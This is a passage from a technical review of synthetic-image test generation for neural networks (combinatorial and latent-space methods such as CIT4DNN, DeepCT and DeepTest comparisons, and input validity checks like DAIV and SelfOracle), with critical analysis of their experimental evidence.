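These counts include disagreements that existed before any transformation. The networks' predictions for the unaltered Group 2 seed already differ by 0.212, so the transformations can't account for all of the 119 failures at a tolerance of 0.1 or the 102 at 0.2. The 19 tests that pass at 0.2 do so because their transformations brought the predictions closer together than they were for the original photograph.

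The 69 failures at 0.3 are better evidence, since in each of them the gap grew by at least 0.088. A fairer count would subtract the seed's own gap. If *G*(*x*) is the gap between the highest and lowest prediction on image *x*, a synthetic image *x′* would fail only if

$$G(x') - G(x) > \text{tolerance}$$

Chandrasekaran and colleagues report the three seed predictions only for Group 2, so readers cannot make this correction for the other 18 seeds from the published figures.

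The experiment also has no control group, so although it shows that images from a pairwise array often change the predictions, random combinations of the same settings might do so just as often. It also doesn't test whether pairs are enough, which would require comparing the pairwise array with a three-way one. *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2021) compares the images with DeepTest's by neuron coverage and leaves the comparison with random testing to future work.

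### Combining scene properties

A tester can describe a scene with parameters and so vary things that rotating a photograph cannot change, such as whether a child is on the road or whether it is day or night. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues do this for a scenario in which a child crosses an intersection in front of an approaching car.

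Their model has ten parameters. Seven describe the surroundings: time of day, haze or fog, street condition, sky, rain, reflections on the road and shadows on the road. The other three describe the person: adult or child, walking, jogging or cycling, and high or low contrast with the background. The number of possible scenes is

$$4 \times 2 \times 5 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 = 11{,}520$$

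Some of these scenes make no sense, so the model has constraints to exclude them. For illustration, Gladisch and colleagues assume that a wet or icy street always has reflections, which removes 2,304 scenes. The open-source tool PICT then covers all the remaining pairs of values with 21 tests. This is close to the minimum, because time of day and street condition alone have 4 × 5 = 20 combinations. Covering all triples takes 73 tests, and covering all eight-way combinations takes 4,393.

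Each test is a description, such as "day, no fog, dry street, cloudy sky, child on foot", which someone has to turn into a picture by rendering the scene in a simulator or filming it in the real world. Many pictures fit the same description, and the array does not determine which one the tester gets. The big advantage of rendering a scene over transforming a photograph is that the simulator records where it placed the child, so the tester knows the correct answer without assuming it is the same as the seed image's.

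Gladisch and colleagues compare their array with random choice only by coverage. Over 100 runs, 21 random tests missed about 28.5 of the 321 possible pairs, and so covered 91%. Fifty random tests missed about three pairs, and 100 usually missed none. The array is most useful for covering the last few pairs, and its advantage should grow as the model gets larger. For a model of roads and lanes with 15 parameters and 1.8 trillion possible states, PICT needed only 420 tests.

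The same method can find gaps in an existing set of images. Gladisch and colleagues applied it to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, treating each of its 34 kinds of labelled region (car, tunnel, sky and so on) as a parameter with the values "present" and "absent". The 2,307 training images they analysed covered 89.8% of the pairs of values, although 13 well-chosen images could have covered them all. Adding four images to the existing set would cover the missing pairs. Some of these pairs are not very informative because they involve labels that have the same value throughout the dataset, such as the label for the car carrying the camera. A tester would learn little about pedestrians from street scenes filmed without that car in view.

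Gladisch and colleagues show how to build a varied dataset with little effort, but they report no failure counts for any network, so their work doesn't show whether the variety exposes more mistakes. The method also depends on which parameters people include in the input model. If nobody lists glare as a parameter, the array can reach 100% coverage without any images that contain glare.

### Combining latent coordinates

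CIT4DNN, a generator presented in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024), takes its parameters from a generative model, so nobody has to list them. The model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of coordinates in a latent space, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes each coordinate towards a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the tester knows how probable each region of the latent space is without looking at any images.

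CIT4DNN divides each coordinate into intervals of equal probability. With four intervals, the cuts are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. If the intervals are labelled A to D from lowest to highest, two coordinates give 16 rectangles, from AA to DD, and each contains about a sixteenth of the probability.

The next step is to choose how unusual the images should be. CIT4DNN measures this by the distance *r* from the centre of the latent space:

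$$r = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_k^2}$$

where z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>k</sub> are the coordinates. With two coordinates, the central 99% of points by distance have *r* between about 0.10 and 3.26, and the central 97% have *r* between about 0.17 and 2.90. A tester who wants rare images can ask for the points that are in the 99% region but outside the 97% region. They form two thin rings, one close to the centre and one far out, and CIT4DNN builds a separate covering array for each.

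The four central rectangles (BB, BC, CB and CC) cannot reach the outer ring, because their farthest corners are only 0.95 from the centre. The covering array has to leave them out, so a pairwise array has to cover 12 rectangles instead of 16. Dola and colleagues illustrate the simpler case in which each interval has to occur at least once per coordinate. Their algorithm produces six tests, and they write that six are required, but four (AB, BA, CD and DC) would be enough.

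Each row of the array then needs an actual point. For row BD, the program draws one value from interval B and another from interval D. Suppose it draws −0.3 and 1.1. This point is only 1.14 from the centre, so it misses the ring. The program then asks a constraint solver for two squared coordinates, v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub>, that satisfy

$$0 < v_1 \le 0.674^2, \qquad 0.674^2 \le v_2 \le 3.255^2, \qquad 2.898^2 \le v_1 + v_2 \le 3.255^2$$

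Using squares turns the distance limit into a limit on a simple sum, which is much easier to solve. One solution is v<sub>1</sub> = 0.04 and v<sub>2</sub> = 9. The program takes the square roots and restores the original signs to get the point (−0.2, 3.0), which is 3.01 from the centre. The decoder then turns this point into an image.

Every coordinate has the same intervals, so swapping two columns of the array produces another correct array with mostly new rows. A tester can therefore make further sets of tests with very little work. Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, points out that the array also doesn't depend on what the pictures show. A tester can reuse one array for any generative model with the same number of coordinates.

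The experiments use more coordinates, divide each into 20 intervals, and require three-way coverage. For handwritten digits from MNIST, the model has nine useful coordinates, which gives 20<sup>9</sup>, or 512 billion, possible rows. Any three coordinates have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, so the array cannot have many fewer than 8,000 rows. CIT4DNN covers the central 99% with 14,658 tests.

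### What CIT4DNN found

An image decoded from latent coordinates has no seed, so it has no known answer to compare with. Dola and colleagues instead run two networks on each image and count a "fault" whenever the networks disagree. Classifiers disagree when they predict different classes. Steering networks disagree only when their predictions have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range, so it is not a fault if both steer left, one gently and one sharply. Dola and colleagues count each failure individually and do not group failures by cause.

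The table compares the central 99% of the latent space with a rare region that contains about 0.01% of the probability. TaxiNet networks predict an aircraft's heading from pictures of a runway, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The Udacity images here come from a driving simulator.

| Dataset | Disagreements, central 99% | Disagreements, rare region |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 768 of 14,658 (5%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (20%) |
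| FashionMNIST clothing | 4,341 of 17,777 (24%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27%) |
| SVHN house numbers | 5,537 of 29,702 (19%) | 7,320 of 29,717 (25%) |
| TaxiNet runways | 1,739 of 13,504 (13%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17%) |
| Udacity driving | 1,567 of 26,028 (6%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6%) |

Rare images cause more disagreement on four of the five datasets, but the difference is large only on MNIST. They make no difference on the driving data, which is closest to the case that motivates the work, a car encountering an unusual scene.

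The disagreement rates for the central region are surprisingly high. Two classifiers can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so on real images their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For the two FashionMNIST networks, that sum is 14% on the real test set, yet they disagree on 24% of the supposedly normal synthetic images. For SVHN, the sum is 8% and the disagreement rate is 19%. Either the covering array produces many hard cases, or many of the decoded images are too blurred or ambiguous to have one right answer.

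Dola and colleagues measure realism for whole sets of images and do not check whether each image is valid. They used a pretrained network to compare the synthetic images with real ones, and they also looked at random samples themselves. By these measures, CIT4DNN's images are about as realistic as random samples from the same autoencoder. For the driving data, this is a low standard, because only 27% of the real test images had a random sample from the autoencoder close to them. The measurements also cover only the central 99%. Dola and colleagues expect that images too far out will stop resembling the training data, but they have not established where that happens.

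The CIT4DNN paper compares its method with three other ways of making images, including SINVAD (2020), which also searches the latent space of an autoencoder. According to the paper's introduction, CIT4DNN achieves 9 times SINVAD's coverage and finds 6.5 times as many faults. The coverage measure favors CIT4DNN because it counts three-way latent combinations, all of which CIT4DNN covers by construction. The fault counts are more mixed in the central region, where SINVAD found more disagreements than CIT4DNN on MNIST (842 against 671) but fewer on the other two datasets. With a second set of tests from a rearranged array, CIT4DNN reached 1,339 on MNIST in 50 seconds, while SINVAD had run for five hours. In a rare region, CIT4DNN found more than 50 times as many disagreements, but SINVAD cannot target that region.

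DeepHyperion-CS, the second tool compared with CIT4DNN, varies features that people have defined, such as the slant of a digit. Dola and colleagues compare the two on MNIST by counting how many combinations of these features the tests contain. CIT4DNN's normal and rare images together contained more combinations after less than two minutes than DeepHyperion-CS's images did after an hour. This is stronger evidence of diversity than the SINVAD comparison, because the features come from DeepHyperion-CS's own method. The comparison does not cover failures.

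Random sampling is the most informative comparison because it uses the same decoder without the array. In the central region, it also reached 100% three-way coverage, but it needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many images. In the rare region, it covered only 85% to 97% after an hour and at least half a billion samples, because almost none of them landed there. The array clearly covers the latent space with fewer images, but Dola and colleagues do not report how many disagreements the random images caused, so it is unknown whether the array's images expose more mistakes than the same number of random ones. A complete array also does not guarantee that the autoencoder has learned the features that matter on the road.

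### Combinations of neurons, and a hybrid

DeepCT also uses combinatorial testing, but it covers combinations of neuron activations, so it has more in common with the coverage-guided generators. In *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) treat each neuron as a parameter with two values, on and off. The tests must cover every on/off combination for each pair of neurons in a layer.

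Their example has four neurons and four tests, with 1 for on and 0 for off:

| Test | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The six pairs of neurons have four combinations each, or 24 in total. The tests cover 20 of them (83%), because n1 always matches n3 and n2 always matches n4. A stricter measure counts a pair only if all four of its combinations occur, which gives 4 out of 6 (67%). Test 4 alone would give 100% plain neuron coverage.

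A tester can choose any combination of brightness and rotation and then make the image, but can't set two neurons directly, so DeepCT has to search for an image that puts them in the required state. For each missing combination, it uses linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints, to look for the smallest pixel change that produces it. Ma and colleagues tested this on two small digit classifiers, using 50 seed images that had each been randomly perturbed 10,000 times without a misclassification. DeepCT found a misclassification for every seed, and by the last layer about 10% of its tests were misclassified. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the seeds were chosen from those on which random testing had failed. The solver also looks for precise changes that random noise is unlikely to hit, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of covering pairs from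 the benefit of having a solver. Ma and colleagues doubt that the solver would scale to large networks.

Differential Combination Testing, a tool that Wang, Ge and colleagues present in *DCT*, mixes combinatorial and neuron-coverage-driven generation. It applies several kinds of transformation to one image, as the combinatorial generator for steering networks does, but picks the combinations at random instead of using a covering array. Neuron coverage and disagreement among three networks guide the search. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of kinds combined from two to five, the total failures they attributed to the three networks rose from 862 to 3,862 on MNIST and from 2,874 to 7,664 on ImageNet.

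Combining more transformations produced more failures but took longer. On MNIST, the running time grew tenfold while the failures grew 4.5-fold, so the tool found fewer than half as many failures per unit of time. On ImageNet, both grew by a factor of about 2.7. Wang and colleagues call the images valid but do not describe any check of whether a person could still recognise them after five operations. Images that nobody can recognise would also make the networks disagree.

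## What did the direct comparison find, and what did it leave unmeasured?

The direct comparison comes from a short 2021 paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who call it preliminary. Their pairwise images activated more neurons than DeepTest's images for nearly every seed. However, the DeepTest images came from the mode that ignores neuron coverage, so neither set came from a search guided by the network's neurons.

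### Two sets of images for each seed

Tian and colleagues had tested DeepTest on three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. The comparison leaves out Epoch, because its trained weights were not available for download, and covers only the convolutional part of Chauffeur.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues reused the 19 seeds and the lists of passing settings from their earlier experiment. For each seed, they made a DeepTest set by applying each passing setting on its own. Group 2 has 28 passing settings, so its DeepTest set has 28 images, while its pairwise array has 121. A larger set would tend to cover more neurons regardless of its quality, so they drew a random subset of the pairwise images the same size as the DeepTest set. They did this five times for each seed.

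They then ran the seed and one set of images through the network and counted every neuron that at least one image activated. They used DeepTest's coverage code and its threshold of 0.2, and kept a separate count for each seed.

The lists of passing settings total 651 DeepTest images for the 19 seeds, compared with 2,046 in the full pairwise arrays. A draw therefore keeps between 19% and 48% of the array, depending on the seed.

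This design has several strengths. Both sets start from the same photograph, use the same settings and contain the same number of images. Repeating the draw makes it less likely that one lucky sample decides the result. The seeds include sharp turns as well as straight roads. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also published their code and data.

### More neurons on both networks

On Rambo, the pairwise images covered more neurons than the DeepTest set for 18 of the 19 seeds, averaged over the five draws. The advantage was large for Groups 2, 7, 8, 9 and 13. On Chauffeur, the pairwise images covered more neurons for all 19 seeds. The difference was marginal for Groups 4, 5 and 20, but for the other 16 seeds, all five draws covered clearly more neurons than the DeepTest set.

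Chandrasekaran and colleagues also measured how much the full arrays add to the seeds' neuron coverage on Chauffeur. Each seed alone covers between 90 neurons (6%) and 318 neurons (22%), and the arrays more than double this count for 16 of the 19 seeds.

The paper contains no statistical test, and its Rambo results are averages that don't show how much the five draws differed. But if both sets were equally likely to have the higher coverage on each seed, the pairwise set would have it on at least 18 of 19 seeds only about once in 26,000 tries. The difference in coverage is therefore probably real, although the seeds come from the same driving data and so are not fully independent.

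### DeepTest without its guidance

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used DeepTest's cumulative mode, which applies single transformations without feedback, and called it "the DeepTest approach". Their abstract describes DeepTest as a tool for maximizing neuron coverage, so readers who see only the abstract could easily miss which mode the comparison used.

DeepTest was probably a weaker baseline without its guided mode, because guided images had covered more neurons than cumulative ones on every network Tian and colleagues tested.

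Chandrasekaran and colleagues excluded the guided mode because it does not guarantee valid images, and they argue that invalid images may never occur in reality. The concern is fair, since guided images can accumulate transformations without limit. But the pairwise images are not guaranteed to be valid either, because the filter checks each setting alone and no step checks the combinations. A road may be easy to recognise after a small rotation or a contrast increase, but not after both plus a blur and a sideways shift.

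### Valid images and failures

Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the combinatorial approach is also better at generating valid images, but they don't report how many images were valid in either set. DeepTest's images would do better on the only check they describe, the filter. Each DeepTest image uses only one setting, which had already passed the filter, so all of them would pass. Many pairwise images would fail because their combined settings shift a prediction by more than 0.1.

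If a single setting shifts the prediction by more than 0.1, the filter rejects the image as invalid and drops the setting, but if a combination of settings causes a shift that large, the oracle counts it as a failure by the network. Either classification could be right for a particular image, but someone would have to look at the image to decide.

The study doesn't compare failures. The oracle that checks for shifts could not have compared them fairly, because the filter had already removed every single-transformation image that would fail at a tolerance of 0.1. Counting disagreements among the networks would have been more informative. Most of the data for this already existed, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues' filter required all three networks' predictions on the single transformations.

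The filter would also have biased that comparison, though less severely. It keeps each network's prediction within 0.1 of its starting value, so the gap between the highest and lowest predictions can grow by at most 0.2 on a DeepTest image, but this limit doesn't apply to the pairwise images.

### One transformation against several

Each DeepTest image in this comparison contains one transformation, while a pairwise image usually contains several. Assuming the split of settings used earlier for Group 2, and that every value, including "no change", occurs about equally often, the average pairwise image contains nearly five. A set of 28 pairwise images then contains about 135 transformations, compared with 28 in the DeepTest set.

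Stacking transformations can raise coverage even if testers pick the combinations at random. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.08 on the seed, a rotation adds 0.07 and extra brightness adds 0.06. Either change alone leaves the neuron below the threshold of 0.2, at 0.15 or 0.14, but both together bring it to 0.21 if the effects add up. Two DeepTest images with one change each would miss this neuron, while one image with both changes would cover it.

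Tian and colleagues give another reason to expect an effect from stacking. They compared the neurons activated by two different transformations of the same photograph, using the Jaccard distance:

$$d(N_1, N_2) = 1 - \frac{|N_1 \cap N_2|}{|N_1 \cup N_2|}$$

Here N<sub>1</sub> and N<sub>2</sub> are the two sets of activated neurons. The distance is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they share no neurons. The median for Chauffeur's convolutional part was 0.53, so more than half of the neurons activated by either image were activated by only one. Tian and colleagues took this as a reason to combine transformations in their guided mode.

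The filter also put the DeepTest set at a disadvantage. All ten blur settings pass for 18 of the 19 seeds, so at least 180 of the 651 DeepTest images (28%) are seeds that have only been blurred, compared with one seventh of the images in DeepTest's original cumulative mode. Blur is one of the weaker ways to activate new neurons. In Rambo's three subnetworks, it activated a median of 18, 23 and 270 extra neurons per seed, while translation activated 143, 167 and 2,316. Blurred images in the pairwise set usually include other transformations, which can activate additional neurons.

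The same confound affects DeepTest's own evidence for guidance, because its guided images contain more transformations than its cumulative ones. The guided search in ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, the tool's public code, also uses different transformation strengths from those printed in the paper. Brightness changes run from −21 to +20 instead of +10 to +100, and scale factors run from 0.5 to 1.9 instead of 1.5 to 6. Guided images can therefore be darker or smaller than the seed, which none of the printed settings allows.

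The guided script for Chauffeur also departs from the published algorithm by returning to the starting picture before it applies the second transformation, which discards the first. Images still accumulate several transformations because the search transforms its saved images again. The script's threshold for Chauffeur's convolutional part is 0.1, although the paper gives 0.2 for all experiments. If Tian and colleagues used these scripts for their published results, the gain they attribute to guidance includes the effects of stacked transformations and different strengths.

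### Rambo's third subnetwork

One part of Rambo may account for most of the large differences: its third subnetwork, S3, which contains 71% of the network's neurons. In their earlier paper, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported how many neurons each seed activates in each subnetwork and how much the full pairwise array adds. The Group 2 seed activates 802 neurons in S3, and the array raises this number by 1,421%:

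$$802 \times (1 + 14.21) \approx 12{,}200$$

The same array adds only about 60 neurons in S1 and 184 in S2, so about 98% of the total gain comes from S3. The table shows the six seeds with this jump in S3 and two others for contrast.

| Seed | S3 neurons active on the seed | Rise with the full array | S3 neurons afterwards | Share of S3 | Large advantage over DeepTest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
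| Group 2 | 802 | 1,421% | about 12,200 | 91% | Yes |
| Group 7 | 1,153 | 1,011% | about 12,800 | 95% | Yes |
| Group 8 | 778 | 1,547% | about 12,800 | 95% | Yes |
| Group 9 | 795 | 1,532% | about 13,000 | 96% | Yes |
| Group 12 | 960 | 1,243% | about 12,900 | 96% | No |
| Group 13 | 808 | 1,503% | about 13,000 | 96% | Yes |
| Group 17 | 822 | 309% | about 3,400 | 25% | No |
| Group 10 | 12,923 | 1% | about 13,100 | 97% | No |

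All five seeds with a large advantage are among the six whose S3 count rises more than tenfold. If the five large advantages were spread at random across the 19 seeds, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,900. It is still an inference that S3 drives these advantages, because the rises come from the full arrays and the comparison has no separate results for each subnetwork.

With the full array, S3 reaches either at most 25% coverage or at least 90% for every seed. (This assumes a count of 1,210 for the Group 19 seed, as the row total implies, because the printed figure of 3,801 looks like a misprint.) The gap between low and high coverage could come from how ARiSE-Lab's code counts neurons. The code rescales each layer for every image, so a neuron can cross the threshold without any change in its own output.

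For example, suppose that for one image, thousands of neurons in a layer output about 0, while the layer's lowest output is −1 and its highest is 5. The outputs of 0 rescale to 0.17, just below the threshold. If the highest output is only 3.5 for another image, the same outputs rescale to 0.22, and the code counts thousands of neurons as newly covered although their outputs have not changed.

With a switch like this, the results would depend heavily on which images were drawn. If only one of Group 2's 121 pairwise images triggered it, a random draw of 28 images would have a 23% chance of including that image. One of the five draws might then cover about 13,400 of Rambo's neurons and the other four about 2,000 each, giving an average of about 4,300, which is far from the coverage of any single draw. This might explain why Group 12 has no large advantage in the comparison even though S3's coverage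 jumps with the group's full array. Alternatively, Group 12's DeepTest images might trigger the same jump, since single transformations can also activate many neurons in S3.

Rambo's unusual input may contribute to the effect. According to Tian and colleagues, the network receives the differences between three consecutive frames. Brightening all three frames equally hardly changes these differences, but brightening only the last one makes nearly every pixel differ from the frame before. ARiSE-Lab's guided script transforms all three frames with slightly different strengths. If Chandrasekaran and colleagues transformed only the last frame, some of the extra neurons may have activated in response to a mismatch that would rarely occur in a real recording.

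S3 can't explain the whole result, because the pairwise images also covered more neurons for at least 12 of the 13 Rambo seeds without a tenfold jump, and for every seed on Chauffeur, which doesn't have this subnetwork. But those differences were mostly smaller on Rambo, and stacking could account for them on both networks.

### One seed at a time

The comparison counts coverage separately for each seed, so a neuron can count as a gain for Group 2 even if another group's original photograph already activates it. The effect is large in S3, where the Group 10 photograph, which shows a nearly straight road, activates all but 550 neurons before any transformation. Group 2's full array adds about 11,400 neurons in S3, so the Group 10 photograph already activates at least 10,800 of them, or 95%. Across Rambo, that photograph activates more neurons (13,852) than the Group 2 seed and its 121 synthetic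 images do together (about 13,400).

Pooled coverage avoids this problem by counting each neuron once across all seeds. Tian and colleagues measured it for 100 untransformed photographs. The next table compares their results with those of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who added each seed's full pairwise array. For the latter, it lists the highest coverage that any single seed reached in each subnetwork.

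| Rambo subnetwork | Best single seed with its full pairwise array | 100 untransformed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| S1 (1,625 neurons) | 573 (35%) | 710 (44%) |
| S2 (3,801 neurons) | about 810 (21%) | 1,146 (30%) |
| S3 (13,473 neurons) | about 13,100 (97%) | 13,008 (97%) |

This comparison is rough because the two sets of photographs come from different recordings of the competition data. Still, 100 different photographs covered clearly more of S1 and S2 than any single seed photograph did with its synthetic variants, even though most seeds had more than 100 variants. A tester who already has many photographs would probably gain much less from the pairwise images than the per-seed figures suggest.

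Pooling the seeds could even change which method wins. Suppose method A adds neurons n1, n2 and n3 for each of two seeds, while method B adds n1 and n2 for one seed and n3 and n4 for the other. Method A wins on each seed by three neurons to two, but over both seeds B covers four neurons and A covers three. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report no pooled results, so it's unclear whether their pairwise images would still win.

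### Pairwise coverage or random combinations

Cutting the pairwise sets down to equal size also meant that they no longer contained every pair of values, as a covering array must. Group 2's array has 121 tests, which suggests that two kinds of transformation have eleven values each. If so, a random draw of 28 tests contains 28 of their 121 pairs of values, or 23%.

The comparison therefore tested random selections from a covering array, and these selections lacked complete pairwise coverage. Random combinations of the same settings might have activated just as many neurons. To learn whether the array itself helps, a tester would have to compare all 121 of its images with images made from 121 random combinations that contain a similar number of transformations.

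Chandrasekaran and colleagues planned a comprehensive comparison with random testing as their next step. Searches for the study's title and its code repository found neither that comparison nor a replication, though either may exist under another name.

The time needed to measure coverage may have discouraged larger experiments. In their earlier paper, Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated that one test on Chauffeur took 18 minutes, because the network processes a batch of 100 frames. A seed with 121 tests would take about 36 hours, and all 2,046 pairwise tests would take almost 26 days. Much of this time was probably avoidable, because ARiSE-Lab's coverage code runs the image through the network again for every layer it checks, when a single run could record all the layers.

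## When is a synthetic image a valid test, and how can that be checked?

A failure on a synthetic image counts against a network only if the image is valid and the oracle gives the right answer, which usually requires the image to keep its original label. Realism affects whether the failure could happen in use. Researchers check these properties using the tested network's output, a second network that measures how familiar an image is, or human judgment. These checks often give different results for the same image.

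### How the properties come apart

An image can be valid without being realistic. DeepJanus, a generator that stores a digit as adjustable curves, turns photographs of house numbers into black-and-white outlines. A street camera would never produce these images, but people can still read many of them.

An image can also be realistic without being valid. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the example of a frame taken around sunset in winter and then darkened by 80%, which may leave it completely black. A camera on an unlit road could well record such a frame, but nobody could tell from it how to steer.

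Finally, an image can be valid and realistic but have a different correct answer from its seed. The latent-space generator SINVAD turned a house number 5 into what people read as a 1. If the network outputs "1", it is right, but the oracle still uses the seed's label, 5, and records a failure. Similarly, a road image shifted far to one side may look natural, as if the car had drifted towards the edge of its lane, but the driver should now steer back.

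Papers use the word "valid" for different combinations of these properties. Riccio and Tonella require only that a person can confidently assign some label from the domain. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) treat an image as valid if it resembles the training data. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) require the image to be an acceptable alteration of the original. The clear 1 made from a 5 meets the first definition, probably meets the second and fails the third. Percentages of "valid" images from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

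### Filters based on the tested network's output

The simplest check is the *t*-way filter, which drops any transformation setting that by itself shifts one of the three networks' predictions by more than 0.1. It requires neither a person nor the correct steering angle. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use it to reduce false alarms, but 0.1 is also their strictest tolerance for identifying failures, so the filter discards as invalid any setting that by itself makes a network fail.

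Suppose a network learned to drive only on overcast days. Adding 30 to the brightness changes its predicted angle by 0.3, although any driver could still see the road. The filter drops this setting, so no test uses that brightness and the weakness goes undetected. If the developers retrain the network to handle bright images, the setting passes the filter, and the improved network is tested on harder images than the original was.

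The filter removed 679 of the 1,330 combinations of seed and setting, or 51%. The published results do not show how many of these gave unrecognisable images and how many exposed real mistakes, but the seed from Group 2 gives some idea. On 29 of its settings, Rambo's prediction is stable but Autumn's or Chauffeur's is not. Whether a person can recognise a road does not depend on which network is tested, so the filter must be wrong for at least one network on each of these settings.

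The filter can also accept images that it should reject. If a network outputs roughly 0 whenever it cannot detect a road, the filter would accept a completely black version of any nearly straight road. This may partly explain why the nearly straight road keeps so many more settings than the sharpest right turn.

Image settings that are each valid alone may produce an invalid image when combined. Suppose the road surface has a pixel value of 100 and the lane marking 160, on a scale that ends at 255. Adding 60 to the brightness gives 160 and 220. Multiplying the original values by a contrast factor of 1.6 gives 160 and 256, which is capped at 255. The marking remains visible in both images. But if the program adds the brightness and then multiplies, it gets 256 and 352, and capping both at 255 makes the road and the marking equally white.

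DeepTest uses a filter of the same kind, but averages over many images. For each transformation and strength, it compares the network's mean squared error on the altered images with its error on the originals, and keeps the setting if

$$|MSE_{(trans,param)} - MSE_{orig}| \le \epsilon$$

The errors are distances from the human driver's angles, so this filter uses more information than the *t*-way one. The developers choose ε by hand. With λ = 5 in the oracle, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the number of single-transformation failures from 95 to 641. Their headline count uses ε = 0.03.

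This filter is circular as well, and its formula shows by how much. Let *p* be the share of images with a given setting on which the network fails. Each of these has a squared error above λ · MSE<sub>orig</sub>, so the average error for the setting must be above *p* · λ · MSE<sub>orig</sub>. The filter allows an average of at most MSE<sub>orig</sub> + ε. It follows that

$$p < \frac{MSE_{orig} + \epsilon}{\lambda \cdot MSE_{orig}}$$

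For Chauffeur, with a reported error of 0.06, ε = 0.03 and λ = 5, the limit is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. If a rotation makes Chauffeur fail on half of all images, the filter removes that rotation and the count includes none of its failures. Because the filter uses an average, it is milder than a limit on each image, and a single large error does not remove a setting. For the same reason, it cannot remove a single night-time frame that a generally harmless setting has made unreadable.

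DeepTest's developers inspected all the failures it reported, including those from simulated rain and fog, and judged 130 of 6,339 (about 2%) to be false alarms. They were judging their own tool's output, and they call the inspection subjective and approximate.

### Measuring how familiar an image is

A validator that doesn't use the tested network's output avoids this circularity. Riccio and Tonella examine two, DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation) and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, as CIT4DNN does. The tester trains the autoencoder on the same images as the network under test, so it usually reconstructs images similar to these well and others badly.

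SelfOracle, originally designed for driving systems, uses the size of the rebuilding error. For an image with *D* pixel values x<sub>i</sub> and rebuilt values x̂<sub>i</sub>, a common form of this error is

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

DAIV's decoder produces two numbers per pixel, an expected value μ̂<sub>i</sub> and a standard deviation σ̂<sub>i</sub> that expresses how uncertain the model is. The score is the probability that these numbers give to the actual image. With normal distributions, its logarithm is, apart from a constant,

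$$R(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[-\log\hat\sigma_i - \frac{(x_i-\hat\mu_i)^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

The same error therefore makes the second term larger where the model's standard deviation is smaller. If a pixel is off by 0.2, the term is 8 for a standard deviation of 0.05 but only 0.125 for one of 0.4. The background of MNIST digits is always black, so a model should have a very small standard deviation there. A faint grey tint across the background could then make an image fail the validity check even though anyone can read it.

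Both tools need a threshold, and they set it in different ways. DAIV requires a second collection of images that certainly do not belong to the domain, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. It tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure:

$$F = \frac{2 \cdot precision \cdot recall}{precision + recall}$$

Suppose there are ten digits and ten pieces of clothing. A low threshold accepts all ten digits and four pieces of clothing, so its precision is 10/14, its recall is 1, and *F* is 0.83. A higher threshold accepts nine digits and one piece of clothing, so precision, recall and *F* are all 0.90, and DAIV selects it. On real data, Dola and colleagues reached an *F* of 0.99 for MNIST digits against clothing, and 0.94 for SVHN house numbers against CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. These scores are good, but telling a digit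 from a shirt is much easier than the validator's actual task, which is to tell a distorted but readable digit from an unreadable one.

SelfOracle sets its threshold using only the training images, so it needs no examples of invalid ones. It fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the rebuilding errors on those images. The tester chooses what share of normal images the validator may wrongly reject, and the curve gives the matching threshold. In the simplest Gamma distribution, the chance of an error above a threshold θ is e<sup>−θ/m</sup>, where *m* is the average error. If *m* is 0.01, a false alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at 0.046, and a rate of 0.01% puts it at 0.092. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, which makes SelfOracle lenient.

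Autoencoders can also misidentify images unlike their training data as familiar. Dola and colleagues note that a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can give SVHN house numbers a higher score than CIFAR-10 photographs. They therefore limited their study to MNIST and SVHN, where this problem does not arise.

### Invalid images and inflated coverage

Dola and colleagues used DAIV to examine DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, three generators guided by neuron coverage. DeepConcolic combines ordinary runs of the network with constraint solving to find inputs that activate chosen neurons. They tested four classifiers for digits and four for house numbers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 seeds per dataset, and DeepConcolic started from a single seed with a 12-hour limit.

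On average, DAIV rejected 42% of the images, but the average hides enormous differences:

| Generator | MNIST digits, share invalid | SVHN house numbers, share invalid |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, one covered rectangle | over 90% | higher than for lighting, on average |
| DeepXplore, small black patches | under 1% | higher than for lighting, on average |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 94% and 63% for two networks, under 1% for the other two | lowest of the three, on average |
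| DLFuzz | 36% to 46% for three networks, under 1% for the fourth | 9% to 20% |
| DeepConcolic | 100% | 100% |

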